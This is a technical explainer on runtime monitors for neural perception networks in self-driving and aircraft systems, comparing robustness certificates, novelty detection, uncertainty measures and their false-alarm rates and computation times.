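# Robustness Checks, Novelty Detectors and Uncertainty Monitors for Neural Perception at Runtime

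## What a runtime monitor has to catch

A runtime monitor watches a neural network while a system is in use and accepts or rejects each of the network's outputs. Engineers propose such monitors mostly for perception networks, which turn camera images or lidar scans into a description of the surroundings, including objects such as pedestrians and stop signs. Self-driving cars and landing drones depend on these networks, and testing before release cannot cover every scene they will meet. The monitor is meant to stop the remaining wrong outputs before they reach the brakes or steering.

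Monitors differ in what they measure. A robustness check tests whether any change to the input, up to a given size, would alter the network's output. A novelty detector measures how far the input lies from the training data. An uncertainty monitor runs several versions of the model on the same input and rejects the output when their results diverge. The three monitors can disagree on the same image, and all three can accept a wrong output. The choice of monitor therefore depends on which errors the system is likely to produce.

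### The network, the monitor and the fallback

*Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) describes a network as a chain of layers. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple nonlinear function, often one that replaces negative values with zero. The values just before the final layer, called features, are a list of numbers that summarises the image. The final layer uses them to compute a raw score for each class, called a logit, and the network predicts the class with the highest logit. The softmax function then exponentiates each logit and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, giving positive numbers that add up to one. Engineers usually treat the largest of these numbers as the network's confidence, but the formula does not make it a trustworthy probability.

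The logit margin is the gap between the highest and second-highest logits. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where this margin is zero. An input's robustness radius is how far the input can change in any direction, under a stated distance measure, without changing the prediction. Finding this radius for a deep network requires a search or a proof.

*Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025) describes how a monitor can use a network's inputs, internal layers or outputs without altering the network. On the road, the monitor has no ground truth to check against, such as a record of whether a pedestrian is really there. A detector can miss an object, report one that isn't there, pick the wrong class or draw the box at the wrong size. Cheng and colleagues list these errors and point out that a monitor can observe none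 of them directly. It has to infer them from something else, such as a second sensor, the previous frames or the state of the network itself.

After a rejection the system needs a fallback. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, found that most monitoring studies don't go beyond raising a flag, and the fallbacks they review all have drawbacks. A simpler controller is hard to design if it also needs to know where the pedestrians are. A human driver may take over too slowly, and emergency braking is itself dangerous on a highway. These drawbacks make false alarms a problem. At ten frames per second, which Cheng and colleagues give as a realistic rate, a monitor that rejects one correct output in a hundred raises about 360 false alarms an hour. The false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs rejected, and the error recall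 is the share of wrong outputs rejected.

### Near the boundary, far from the data

An input is near-boundary if a small change would move it into another predicted class. An input is novel if it is unlike the training data, whether or not the network classifies it correctly. An input can have either property, both or neither. The examples that follow use a network that sorts what it finds on the road into cars, trucks, cyclists and pedestrians.

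A silver saloon in daylight, two car lengths ahead, is familiar and far from any boundary. The monitor should let it through.

A pickup with a covered bed, seen from behind, is also familiar if the training set holds hundreds of examples. But it resembles both a car and a truck, and a slight change of angle may flip the label. The fallback can be mild in such a case. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that the system could report "vehicle" when the scores for "car" and "truck" are close.

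If a dog crosses the road, a network with no class for dogs may still return an answer far from any decision boundary. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a classifier trained only to tell cars from trucks may confidently label a dog a truck if some of the dog's features happen to match those that separate the two vehicles. Such errors are common. Cheng and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits and gave it 10,000 pictures of clothing. It labeled about 4,000 of them as digits with over 95 percent confidence.

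The underside of an overturned truck half hidden by fog resembles little in the training set, so a novelty detector could reject the input. The scores for truck and car may also nearly tie, in which case a robustness check could reject it too.

A runtime monitor also has to catch familiar-looking inputs that the network misclassifies with confidence. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses traffic signs to distinguish this error from two related ones. A Chinese sign in front of a car built for Europe lies outside the conditions the designers planned for. A rare European sign lies inside them, but too few training images show it. In the third case, a novelty detector would not flag the sign because the training set covers it, but the network may still have failed to learn it because the developers chose training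 settings that gave the best overall score.

Errors on familiar inputs are easy to find. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) reports a test in which a standard image network classified 93.7 percent of unaltered pictures correctly, so it got about one in sixteen wrong on pictures from the same collection as its training data. Some such errors come with high confidence. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) describes a strong network that wrongly labeled one test photograph a typewriter keyboard with 83 percent confidence and another a stone wall with 88 percent. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes looking inside the network for such cases. An image can be valid and the output confident even though the internal features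 the network normally relies on are absent, and a monitor could test for those features. This would help with one cause of confident errors on familiar inputs, but not with cases where the usual features are present and misleading.

### Five points on a plane

The distances can be computed exactly in a small example with two equally common classes. Each class is Gaussian with variance one in both directions, and the centres are at (−2, 0) and (2, 0). The classifier uses the sign of the first coordinate, x₁, so its decision boundary is the line x₁ = 0 and the robustness radius of any point is |x₁|. No classifier has a lower error rate for these Gaussians.

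The log-odds in favour of the right-hand class are half the difference between the squared distances to the two centres: ((x₁ + 2)² − (x₁ − 2)²) / 2 = 4x₁. The second coordinate cancels, so a point one unit from the boundary has log-odds of 4, or 98 percent confidence, whatever its second coordinate.

Suppose a robustness check demands a radius of at least 0.5, and a distance detector demands that the nearest class centre lie within 3.

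| Point | Distance to boundary | Distance to nearest centre | Confidence | Robustness check | Distance detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0) | 0.1 | 1.9 | 60% | rejects | accepts |
| (2, 9) | 2 | 9 | 99.97% | accepts | rejects |
| (0.1, 9) | 0.1 | 9.2 | 60% | rejects | rejects |
| (2, 0.3) | 2 | 0.3 | 99.97% | accepts | accepts |
| (−1.5, 0), truly right-hand class | 1.5 | 0.5 | 99.75%, for the wrong class | accepts | accepts |

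A plain confidence threshold adds nothing here because confidence depends only on x₁, so requiring 88 percent confidence rejects the same points as requiring a radius of 0.5. In a deep network, the two checks can reject different points because the scores can change steeply in one place and slowly in another.

An ensemble, meaning several classifiers fitted separately, falls in between. Suppose each member has a straight boundary through the origin, tilted slightly differently. At height 9, a tilt of three degrees moves the boundary sideways by almost half a unit, enough to split the vote at (0.1, 9). Flipping the label at (2, 9) would take a tilt of more than twelve degrees, which is unlikely with plenty of data. The members would then agree on a point nine units from anything they were fitted to. Deep networks can have more flexible boundaries, so this example shows only that agreement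 does not guarantee that an input is familiar.

The 99.97 percent for the point (2, 9) is calculated correctly, and the label is almost certainly right if one of the two Gaussians produced the point. But either class would produce a point that far from its centre less than once in 10¹⁷ draws, which is strong evidence that it came from somewhere else. In that case the formula does not apply. The distance detector catches the point only because it measures both coordinates. The classifier uses only one, and a detector limited to that feature could not distinguish (2, 9) from (2, 0). Li and colleagues raise the same problem with real networks, arguing that training on a set of classes does not favour features that do not help separate those classes.

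On ordinary data from the two Gaussians, the robustness check is far more useful than the distance detector. About 2.3 percent of points fall on the wrong side of the boundary, mostly close to it. The robustness check rejects 73 percent of these errors, along with 4.5 percent of the correct outputs, while the distance detector rejects fewer than 2 percent of the errors. The ranking may well reverse on points from a third source high above both classes, so a comparison between the two monitors depends heavily on the mix of inputs in the test.

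Neither helps with the last row. At (−1.5, 0), roughly one point in 400 belongs to the right-hand class, as the stated confidence implies, and the other 399 are labelled correctly. Any monitor that works from position alone must treat all 400 alike. Only outside information, such as a reading from another sensor, could identify the misclassified one. A monitor might do a little better on real images, since a network discards much of what a picture contains and the monitor might recover some of it.

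### Two kinds of uncertainty

Much of the literature on monitors uses a different pair of terms, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the data, so even the best possible model could give only probabilities. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing which model is right, and more information could in principle remove it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman contrast a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may give even odds in both cases, but a dictionary would remove only the uncertainty about the word.

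An experiment by Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, gives some support to equating near-boundary inputs with aleatoric uncertainty and novel inputs with epistemic uncertainty. They trained networks on handwritten digits, including many deliberately ambiguous ones, and then showed them pictures of clothing. The entropy of the softmax output, a measure of how evenly the output spreads over the classes, separated clear digits from ambiguous ones but took arbitrary values on clothing. A density estimate, which scores how close an input's features lie to those of the training set, separated clothing from digits but could not tell clear digits from ambiguous ones. The density result held for a network whose training limited how far each layer can stretch its input, but failed for two older designs.

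Being near a decision boundary only roughly matches aleatoric uncertainty, because the boundary belongs to a particular network, whereas the uncertainty concerns the data. A network trained on too few examples of two distinct signs may place its boundary through images of one of them. Inputs near that boundary have a definite label, but the network lacks training data. Even true overlap between classes depends on what the system measures. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two classes that overlap on one feature and separate cleanly once a second is added. The 60 percent at (0.1, 0) might likewise become near certainty with a better camera.

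Distance from the training data fits epistemic uncertainty no better. Someone who knows the two Gaussians has no epistemic uncertainty about the odds at (2, 9). They can still doubt whether the Gaussians apply there, but that is uncertainty about the choice of model, which Hüllermeier and Waegeman consider very difficult to capture, let alone quantify. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) object to the often-quoted claim that epistemic uncertainty rises away from the training data while aleatoric uncertainty does not. They attribute the confusion to researchers using these two terms for at least half a dozen different quantities.

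The definitions also conflict with one another. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, describes a learner who has narrowed the chance of an event to either zero or one. The learner's epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if the term means disagreement between the remaining candidates, but close to zero if it means the number of candidates left. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves a related conflict. In his construction, all training inputs come from one place, while a hidden coin toss fixes the label at another. The standard formula counts the uncertainty about that label as entirely epistemic, yet no amount of further data from the first place reduces it, and a single label from the second removes it. The driving equivalent would be collecting more daytime footage to settle how the system should interpret a road at night.

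An uncertainty measure's name is a poor guide to what it detects. *Position* (2026), a paper on how to represent uncertainty, cites experiments by Mucsányi and colleagues in which measures labelled aleatoric recognised inputs from a foreign source better than measures labelled epistemic. Someone choosing a monitor is probably better off asking which distance it responds to.

### New classes, changed conditions and attacks

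A scene can be novel in its content or its appearance, and *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats these as separate axes. A system may meet a bicycle when it has no class for bicycles, or it may meet familiar objects at night. The second case is covariate shift, which Hodge and colleagues define as a change in the distribution of inputs while the probability of each label for a given input stays the same. They also describe concept shift, where the inputs stay the same and the correct labels change.

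The term "semantic shift" means different things in different papers. Li and colleagues use it for new classes. Ferreira and colleagues call new classes novelty threats and use "semantic shift" for known classes with unfamiliar attributes, such as pedestrians in winter coats when all the training pictures were taken in summer.

The right fallback depends on whether the input shows a new class or a covariate shift. The network cannot correctly classify an object from a new class, so Ferreira and colleagues advise against any recovery that relies on a better estimate from the same model. After a covariate shift, the right answer is still among the network's classes, and noise removal or a backup sensor may recover it. Often the network is right without either. When Guérin and colleagues doubled the brightness of their test pictures, accuracy fell from 93.7 to 80.4 percent. At four times the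 brightness, it fell to 37.9 percent. A detector that rejected every picture at double brightness would discard about four correct outputs for each error it stopped. Partly for this reason, Guérin and colleagues distinguish out-of-distribution detection, which looks for inputs from a different source than the training data, from out-of-model-scope detection, which looks for inputs that the particular network gets wrong.

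A monitor can catch some unsuitable inputs without a learned detector. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) studies a network that finds the runway during landing, and checks the aircraft's position and attitude against the limits of a normal approach. This rule can reject an image before the network runs. It can also reveal problems in the training data, since only 64 percent of the 12,212 training images in the public dataset used in the study fell within the limits.

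An adversarial input is one that someone has deliberately altered to make the network fail, often too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers disagree about how to classify these inputs. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) lists them under covariate shift, Dario and colleagues count them as errors on familiar data, and Ferreira and colleagues give them their own category. For a monitor, an input's distance to the decision boundary matters more than its category. If an attacker flips the prediction by changing an image by at most some distance, the original image lies within that distance of the altered one and has a different prediction. The altered image's robustness radius is therefore no larger than that distance, however confident the network is. An exact robustness check with at least that radius, in the same distance measure, would reject the altered image. Black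 lines painted on a road to pass for a lane marking are also an attack, but they are a large, visible change, so a check sized for faint noise is not guaranteed to catch them.

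## Computing a robustness check on each input

For the two Gaussians, the distance to the decision boundary was |x₁|. A deep network has no such formula, so a robustness check has to compute a bound on the distance instead, and finish before the next camera frame arrives.

### The radius and its bounds

A network N computes a list of logits N(x) from an input x. The robustness radius r(x) is the largest ε for which every input x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε gets the same predicted class as x. Here ‖x′ − x‖ is the distance between x′ and x. The ℓ₂ distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values, and the ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any pixel value.

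The same robustness radius can allow very different changes on images of different sizes. If pixel values are scaled to run from 0 to 1, an ℓ₂ radius of 0.3 on a handwritten digit of 28 by 28 pixels allows one pixel to change by 76 of the 255 grey levels, or every pixel to change by just under three. On a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values, the same radius allows every value to change by only about a fifth of a level. A radius that seems large on a small benchmark image may therefore be negligible on a camera frame.

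A certificate proves that the radius r(x) is at least ε, and a counterexample, an input at distance d with a different class, proves that it is at most d. For some inputs, the monitor has neither. A cautious monitor rejects them, and some of those rejections will be false alarms caused mainly by a weak proof method rather than by the image.

### Bounding every neuron

Bound propagation is one way to get a certificate. It computes lower and upper limits on each neuron's value over all permitted inputs, layer by layer, and ends with a lower limit on the logit margin. If that limit is positive, no permitted change can alter the class.

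The result depends on how much information about the input the limits retain. Suppose an input x lies between −1 and 1, two neurons compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and the margin is 1.5 minus their sum. The sum equals |x|, so the margin never drops below 0.5. Plain intervals give only a range of 0 to 1 for each neuron, which allows a sum of 2 and a margin of −0.5. Linear limits keep the dependence on x. Over this range, max(0, x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and max(0, −x) is at most (1 − x)/2. These two limits add up to 1, which gives the correct minimum margin of 0.5.

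Linear limits are rarely this exact in a real network, so bound propagation is incomplete, meaning it can fail to prove that a robust input is robust. Complete verification avoids this by splitting the problem into cases. If one case covers x ≥ 0 and the other x < 0, both neurons are linear within each case, and even plain intervals give the right answer. Leaving rounding aside, a complete verifier always finds a proof or a counterexample if given enough time. But each neuron whose input could be on either side of zero may double the number of cases, so thirty such neurons can produce a billion cases.

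*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 verification tools on shared networks, mostly with ℓ∞ changes for the image tasks. On small collision-avoidance networks for aircraft, with about 13,000 parameters each, the best complete tools proved all 139 of the properties that hold. A simple baseline that searches for a counterexample and then tries bound propagation once proved 54 of them.

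Image classifiers are harder to verify. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 160 of 200 cases on networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters that sort photographs into 100 classes. Most of its proofs took between 2 and 30 seconds. The benchmark's designers had removed images that basic bound propagation could certify, so a monitor would also meet easier images than these. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of the largest image classifier, VGG-16, which has 138 million parameters. Fifteen of these proofs took less than half a minute each, and the other three took more than 17 minutes each. The properties covered changes to as few as one pixel and as many as all of them.

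The traffic-sign networks gave the least encouraging result for a driving system. The winning tool found counterexamples in 36 of 45 cases, and no tool proved any image robust. These networks restrict most of their weights to plus or minus one, so the result may not apply to ordinary networks.

Bound propagation and complete verification do not require special training, but proofs are much easier to obtain if the developers trained the network for verification. This training lowers accuracy. One network in the competition, trained to withstand changes of 2/255 on small photographs in ten classes, classified 83.5 percent correctly and 66.0 percent both correctly and with a certificate. A network of the same design trained for 8/255 classified 57.2 percent correctly and 35.5 percent both correctly and with a certificate. About 5 percent of 60,000 checks on six such networks were still undecided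 after 1,000 seconds.

A certificate is also only as reliable as the program that issues it. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a required counterexample, though the winner did so only once. Some errors would go unnoticed. For example, on two small vision transformers, one tool reported 200 proofs in about a second each, while the winner proved 123. The designers had filtered out images with known counterexamples, so this benchmark can do little to show whether the other 77 proofs are sound.

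### The Lipschitz test

Lipschitz certification does nearly all of its work before the system goes into use. Let c be the predicted class and i any other class, and write mᵢ(x) for the gap between their logits, N(x)_c − N(x)ᵢ. Suppose a constant Lᵢ limits how fast this gap can change, so that for every pair of inputs

|mᵢ(x) − mᵢ(x′)| ≤ Lᵢ ‖x − x′‖.

If x′ lies within ε of x, the gap can shrink by at most Lᵢε, so mᵢ(x′) ≥ mᵢ(x) − Lᵢε. If mᵢ(x) > Lᵢε for every class i other than c, all the gaps stay positive. Class c then keeps the highest logit throughout the ball of radius ε around x, and the monitor can certify the output.

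The constant Lᵢ is computed from the weights. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix, and the matrix's operator norm is the largest factor by which it can increase a vector's ℓ₂ length. Replacing negative values with zero never moves two points further apart, so the product of the norms of all layers but the last bounds how far the features can move per unit of change in the input. Multiplying this product by the length of the difference between the two classes' rows in the final matrix gives Lᵢ.

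If the margin is 5.1, the bound is 12 and the perturbation is 0.3, the gap can shrink by at most 12 × 0.3 = 3.6. This is less than 5.1, so the test passes with 1.5 to spare. The largest radius the test can certify against this class is 5.1/12 = 0.425. The monitor still has to check the remaining classes, because the runner-up doesn't always determine the result. If another class trails by 6.0 with a bound of 21, its gap could shrink by as much as 21 × 0.3 = 6.3, which is more than 6.0, and the monitor would have to reject the output.

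This test is simple, but it can reject inputs that are robust. In the small example above, each of the two matrices stretches by √2, so the bound is 2 even though the margin never changes faster than 1. At x = 0 the margin is 1.5, and a test at ε = 1 rejects the input because 1.5 is less than 2. Multiplying the norms assumes that the direction one layer stretches most is also the direction the next layer stretches most, which is not true here. In an ordinary deep network these overestimates multiply across layers, so the test usually certifies little unless training has kept the norms small.

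Because the constants are the same for every image, the test is a threshold on the logit gaps. If the constants were also equal for all pairs of classes, the monitor would accept exactly the outputs whose logit margin exceeds Lε, as a simple margin threshold would. The Lipschitz calculation adds a separate threshold for each pair of classes and a proof of what each threshold guarantees.

In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) built such a test and used a program verifier to prove its code correct. Their certifier computes the bounds once per network, which took 17 minutes for a digit classifier and 19 hours for one for small colour photographs. Checking each output then takes about 8 milliseconds, including reading and printing text, regardless of network size. They trained their networks with a method from Leino,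 Wang and Fredrikson (2021) that rewards small bounds.

Verified robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and the certifier certifies. The last column below is calculated from the two before it and gives the false alarm rate if the certifier is used as a monitor.

| Test images | ℓ₂ size certified | Accuracy | Verified robust accuracy | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
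| Handwritten digits | 0.3 | 98.4% | 95.4% | 3% |
| Clothing | 0.25 | 89.1% | 79.5% | 11% |
| Colour photographs, ten classes | 0.141 | 57.7% | 36.0% | 38% |

Even the 3 percent rate on digits would mean about 1,100 false alarms an hour at ten frames per second. Results on the photographs are poor partly because the certifier handles only a plain type of network. Tobler and colleagues cite 78.1 percent as the best verified robust accuracy on the same photographs at the same size, but that result used more advanced networks and a certifier whose code has not been proved correct.

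They also tested the certifier that Leino and colleagues had released, and found two programming errors and a rounding problem, each of which could make it certify outputs that were not robust. In one demonstration, they prepared a digit network for which the older program reported a verified robust accuracy of 98.4 percent at an ℓ₂ distance of 1.58. Attacks within that distance changed the class on 8,682 of the 10,000 test images. The underlying method also estimated the operator norms with a procedure that approaches the true value from below, and an estimate even slightly too low cannot guarantee robustness. The verified program therefore uses a procedure that approaches the true value from above.

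### Rounding errors

The verified certifier's proof applies to a network that computes with exact real numbers, but a deployed network rounds after every operation. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, found that the slack in the Lipschitz bound is not enough to cover the rounding error. Each of the three networks in the table had certified inputs whose class changed within the certified distance.

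Those failures occurred only at distances between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, far too small to be of interest. At the distances in the table, a search among ordinary 8-bit images found no failures. Murray then altered the digit network's internal constants so that large values cancelled in exact arithmetic but left big rounding errors in practice. Accuracy hardly changed and the certifier still approved 9,549 test images, but the search now found failures for 24 of them at the standard distance. Rounding is therefore a minor worry for developers who trained the network themselves, but they have reason to account for it if they downloaded the network from a stranger.

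His remedy is to require the margin to exceed Lᵢε plus a bound on how much rounding can shift the logits anywhere in the ball. In the worked example, that bound would have to be less than the spare 1.5. With 32-bit numbers, the stricter test lowered verified robust accuracy from 95.4 to 95.2 percent on digits and from 36.0 to 17.0 percent on photographs. Measuring the rounding in advance with a more precise run of the network raised the figure for photographs to 27.5 percent. With 64-bit numbers, the stricter test did not lower verified robust accuracy.

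The new certifier takes 2 to 16 milliseconds per input on a laptop processor, and it computes the norms for the photograph network in about 20 seconds instead of many hours. Murray also ran a linear bound propagation tool on the same networks, with ℓ∞ boxes small enough to fit inside the ℓ₂ balls, which made the task easier. In exact arithmetic, the tool did better on photographs (41.3 percent against 36.0) but much worse on clothing (49.4 against 79.5). Another type of check may therefore not work as well on networks trained for small Lipschitz bounds.

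### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing treats the network as a black box, so its size and design don't matter to the proof. The monitor adds random Gaussian noise to the image many times, runs the network on each copy, and takes the class that wins the most votes. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the winner of this vote cannot change within an ℓ₂ distance of

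R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise on each pixel value, p_A is a lower limit on the winning class's probability, and p_B is an upper limit on the probability of any other class. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, Φ⁻¹(p_A) is 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(p_B) is −2.33, so R = 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58.

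The formula gives the distance from a point to a flat decision boundary. If noise leaves the point on its own side of the boundary 99 percent of the time, the boundary is 2.33 standard deviations of the noise away. The proof shows that, for the same probability, no other boundary shape lets a smaller shift overturn the vote.

The monitor has to estimate p_A from a finite number of runs, which take most of the computation. If all of 100 noisy copies get the same class, p_A is at least 0.933 with 99.9 percent confidence, and the certified radius for σ = 0.25 is 0.38. If all of 100,000 copies agree, the radius is 0.95, which is two and a half times as large for a thousand times the computation. The certificate is therefore statistical, and the designer chooses in advance the small probability that it is wrong.

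The method has two further drawbacks. The certificate covers the vote, not the network's answer on the clean image, so the system has to act on the vote. Also, a σ of 0.25 is heavy noise, about 64 grey levels per pixel value, which an ordinary network handles poorly. Developers therefore train the network on noisy images, which usually reduces its accuracy on clean ones somewhat.

### Attacks and random samples

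An attack searches for a counterexample. A common method changes the image in small steps, using the gradient to reduce the logit margin, and moves the image back whenever it is further than ε from the original. It works with any distance measure and needs no special training. If it reaches another class, the radius is at most ε, but a failed search doesn't prove that the radius is larger.

Comparing attacks with certificates can show how much of the false alarm rate a better proof could remove. On the digit network, Tobler and colleagues certified 95.7 percent of test images, and several attacks failed on 97.5 percent. Only 1.7 percent were neither certified nor successfully attacked. The other rejected images have a radius below 0.3, so a better certifier would still reject them.

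Random sampling takes even less computation but proves much less. If 300 random changes all leave the class unchanged, then with 95 percent confidence fewer than about 1 percent of such changes would alter it. This is useful for assessing sensor noise but can be badly misleading about the radius. In an image with 3,072 values, a random change of length ε typically moves the image towards a flat boundary by only ε/55. A boundary at distance ε/5 would be eleven standard deviations away, so practically no random sample would cross it, although an attack would find it easily.

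### The time between frames

A monitor has 100 milliseconds per image at ten frames per second and 33 milliseconds at thirty. The table compares these limits with published times. The times for complete verification come from Ladner and colleagues, and those for the next two methods come from Murray.

| Method | What acceptance proves | Usual distance | Time for one image | Special training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
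| Complete verification | Radius at least ε | ℓ∞ | 9 seconds to 18 minutes (VGG-16) | Optional, makes proofs easier |
| Linear bound propagation | Radius at least ε | ℓ∞ | 92 to 547 ms on a GPU (small networks) | Optional, makes proofs easier |
| Lipschitz test | Radius at least ε | ℓ₂ | 2 to 16 ms on a laptop processor | Needed in practice |
| Randomized smoothing | Radius of the vote at least R, with stated confidence | ℓ₂ | 100 to 100,000 runs of the network | Noisy images |
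| Attack | Nothing (a rejection proves a radius of at most ε) | Any | Tens to thousands of runs of the network | None |

Only the Lipschitz test is comfortably fast enough to run on each input. A car at motorway speed covers about 270 metres in the 9 seconds that the quickest VGG-16 proof took. Running many proofs in parallel would let the monitor check every frame, but each result would still arrive long after the car had acted on the output. Complete verification is more useful before release, for example to measure how many robust images a faster check would wrongly reject.

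Bound propagation can barely keep up with ten frames per second on the smallest network, and all the networks in that comparison are much smaller than a modern object detector. At the same frame rate, smoothing with 100 copies of each frame would need a thousand runs of the network per second. A powerful processor can do this for a small classifier by processing the copies in batches, but a car's computer also has to run other tasks.

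### Comparing with earlier inputs

*Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (2025) describes a test that takes less computation. It uses only the network's inputs and outputs, and runs the network only once per input. The monitor stores each input and its output. When a new input arrives, the monitor searches for stored inputs within a distance ε and raises an alarm if any of them led to a clearly different output.

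An alarm from this test is as conclusive as a successful attack, and it applies to both inputs. The pair doesn't show which of the two outputs is wrong, but that hardly matters for triggering a fallback. The absence of an alarm proves very little, because the monitor can use only inputs that the system has encountered, so it can't raise an alarm on the first frame of a drive.

Searching the store takes most of the computation. After an hour at ten frames per second the store holds 36,000 images, and comparing a new image of 150,528 values with each of them takes about 5.4 billion subtractions. The paper therefore concentrates on search structures that find close neighbours quickly as the store grows.

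For camera images, the choice of distance is probably the harder problem. If the scene brightens by one grey level, an image of that size moves by an ℓ₂ distance of 1.5, five times the 0.3 used for digits. At that threshold, two successive frames from a moving car would almost never count as close, and the monitor would raise no alarm whatever the network did. A distance between feature lists, or a much larger ε, would produce matches, but some matched frames would show scenes that really differ, such as a traffic light before and after it turns red. An alarm would then no longer prove an error.

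### Bounding boxes and steering angles

So far the output has been a class, which either changes or doesn't. A detector's boxes and a steering angle change slightly with almost any change of input, so the designer has to specify how much change is acceptable before robustness can be proved.

For a detector, the check has to show that the object is still found, its class stays the same and its box stays roughly in place. The competition's benchmark for YOLO, a widely used family of detectors, covers the first two, but its description gives no tolerance for the box's position. According to Ladner and colleagues, a property holds if at least one box still predicts the same object with enough confidence under every permitted change. The winner proved 66 of 72 cases, on a much reduced network with images of 52 by 52 pixels. The benchmark applies to the network's raw output, before the usual step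 that discards overlapping boxes, so a full check would also have to cover that step.

A fixed tolerance in pixels doesn't suit objects of every size. If a proof shows that no edge of a box can move by more than 5 pixels, a box of 100 by 100 pixels could shrink to 90 by 90, keeping 81 percent of its area. A box of 20 by 20 around a distant pedestrian could shrink to 10 by 10, keeping only 25 percent. The tolerance should therefore depend on the size of the box. A designer may also want a stricter limit on shrinking than on growing, since a box that is too small leaves part of the pedestrian outside it.

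For a steering angle f(x), the natural requirement is that |f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ τ for every x′ within ε of x, where τ is the largest acceptable error. If the angle changes by at most L degrees per unit of distance, it can change by at most Lε, so the Lipschitz test passes when Lε ≤ τ. This condition does not depend on the image, so the test accepts either every frame of a drive or none of them. With L = 12 and ε = 0.3, for example, the angle could change by up to 3.6 degrees on every frame. A class check avoids this problem because the logit gaps differ from image to image.

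The monitor can make its verdict depend on the frame again in two ways. It can use bound propagation or a local Lipschitz constant to compute a bound that holds only near the current image, but it must then repeat the slow part of the work for every frame. Or it can test the angle against limits from another source. If the lane and the car's speed allow −2 to 6 degrees and the output could move by 3.6 degrees, the monitor rejects an output of 1 degree because it might reach −2.6, but accepts an output of 2 degrees because it would stay between −1.6 and 5.6.

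The competition also includes a network that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. Its designers joined it to a second network that generates the camera image from the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers that stand for the surroundings. The check covers a range for each of these four numbers instead of changes to thousands of pixels, and has to show that the steering output stays close to a simple linear rule. Nine of the 13 tools settled all 60 cases. Varying the aircraft's position is a far more meaningful change than adding faint noise to every pixel, but the proof applies to generated images, so it holds on a real taxiway only to the extent that the generator reproduces what the camera would capture.

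## What a robustness check catches and what it lets through

A robustness check can stop errors only if wrong outputs tend to have smaller robustness radii than correct ones. This held by construction in the example with two Gaussians, since most errors lay close to the boundary, but someone has to measure whether it holds for a trained network.

### The first test

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification*, measured ℓ∞ radii for six kinds of input: correctly classified images, misclassified images, and adversarial images from four attacks. Two of the attacks took a single step of fixed size, 0.1 or 0.05 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. The other two searched for the smallest change that would alter the class, one with access to the network's weights and the other only to its outputs. The test used the first 100 images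 of each kind.

The first network classified handwritten digits and had only 100 neurons, few enough for a complete verifier. The verifier could only determine whether a radius exceeded a given size, so Liu and colleagues used binary search to estimate each radius. Each query took 11 seconds on average, and each radius needed eight or nine queries. An incomplete verifier took less than a second per query. It proved no radius for some images, and for the rest its radii were between 44 and 100 percent of the exact ones. With both verifiers, radii were much larger for correctly classified images than for misclassified and adversarial ones.

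The main result comes from a larger digit network with 98.62 percent accuracy. The complete verifier found no exact radii for this network even after several days, so the table uses the incomplete verifier. The table shows the share of each kind of image that a check would reject at different thresholds.

| Threshold | Correct outputs | Errors on ordinary images | Single-step attack (0.1) | Smallest-change attack (using weights) |
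|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0% | 28% | 42% | 77% |
| 0.008 | 2% | 66% | 88% | 96% |
| 0.010 | 3% | 75% | 95% | 100% |
| 0.012 | 8% | 89% | 99% | 100% |
| 0.016 | 24% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With a threshold of 0.01, about two and a half grey levels, the check rejected 75 percent of the errors and 3 percent of the correct outputs. At these rates, it would reject about 104 of the 138 errors and about 296 correct outputs across all 10,000 test images, or roughly three false alarms for every error caught. Accuracy would rise from 98.6 percent on all outputs to 99.6 percent on the accepted ones.

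These rates are rough, since three rejections in 100 are compatible with a true rate from under 1 percent to over 8 percent. A second, random sample gave similar results, with 80 percent of errors and 4 percent of correct outputs rejected. But the network made only 138 errors on the whole test set, so the two samples of 100 errors must have shared at least 62.

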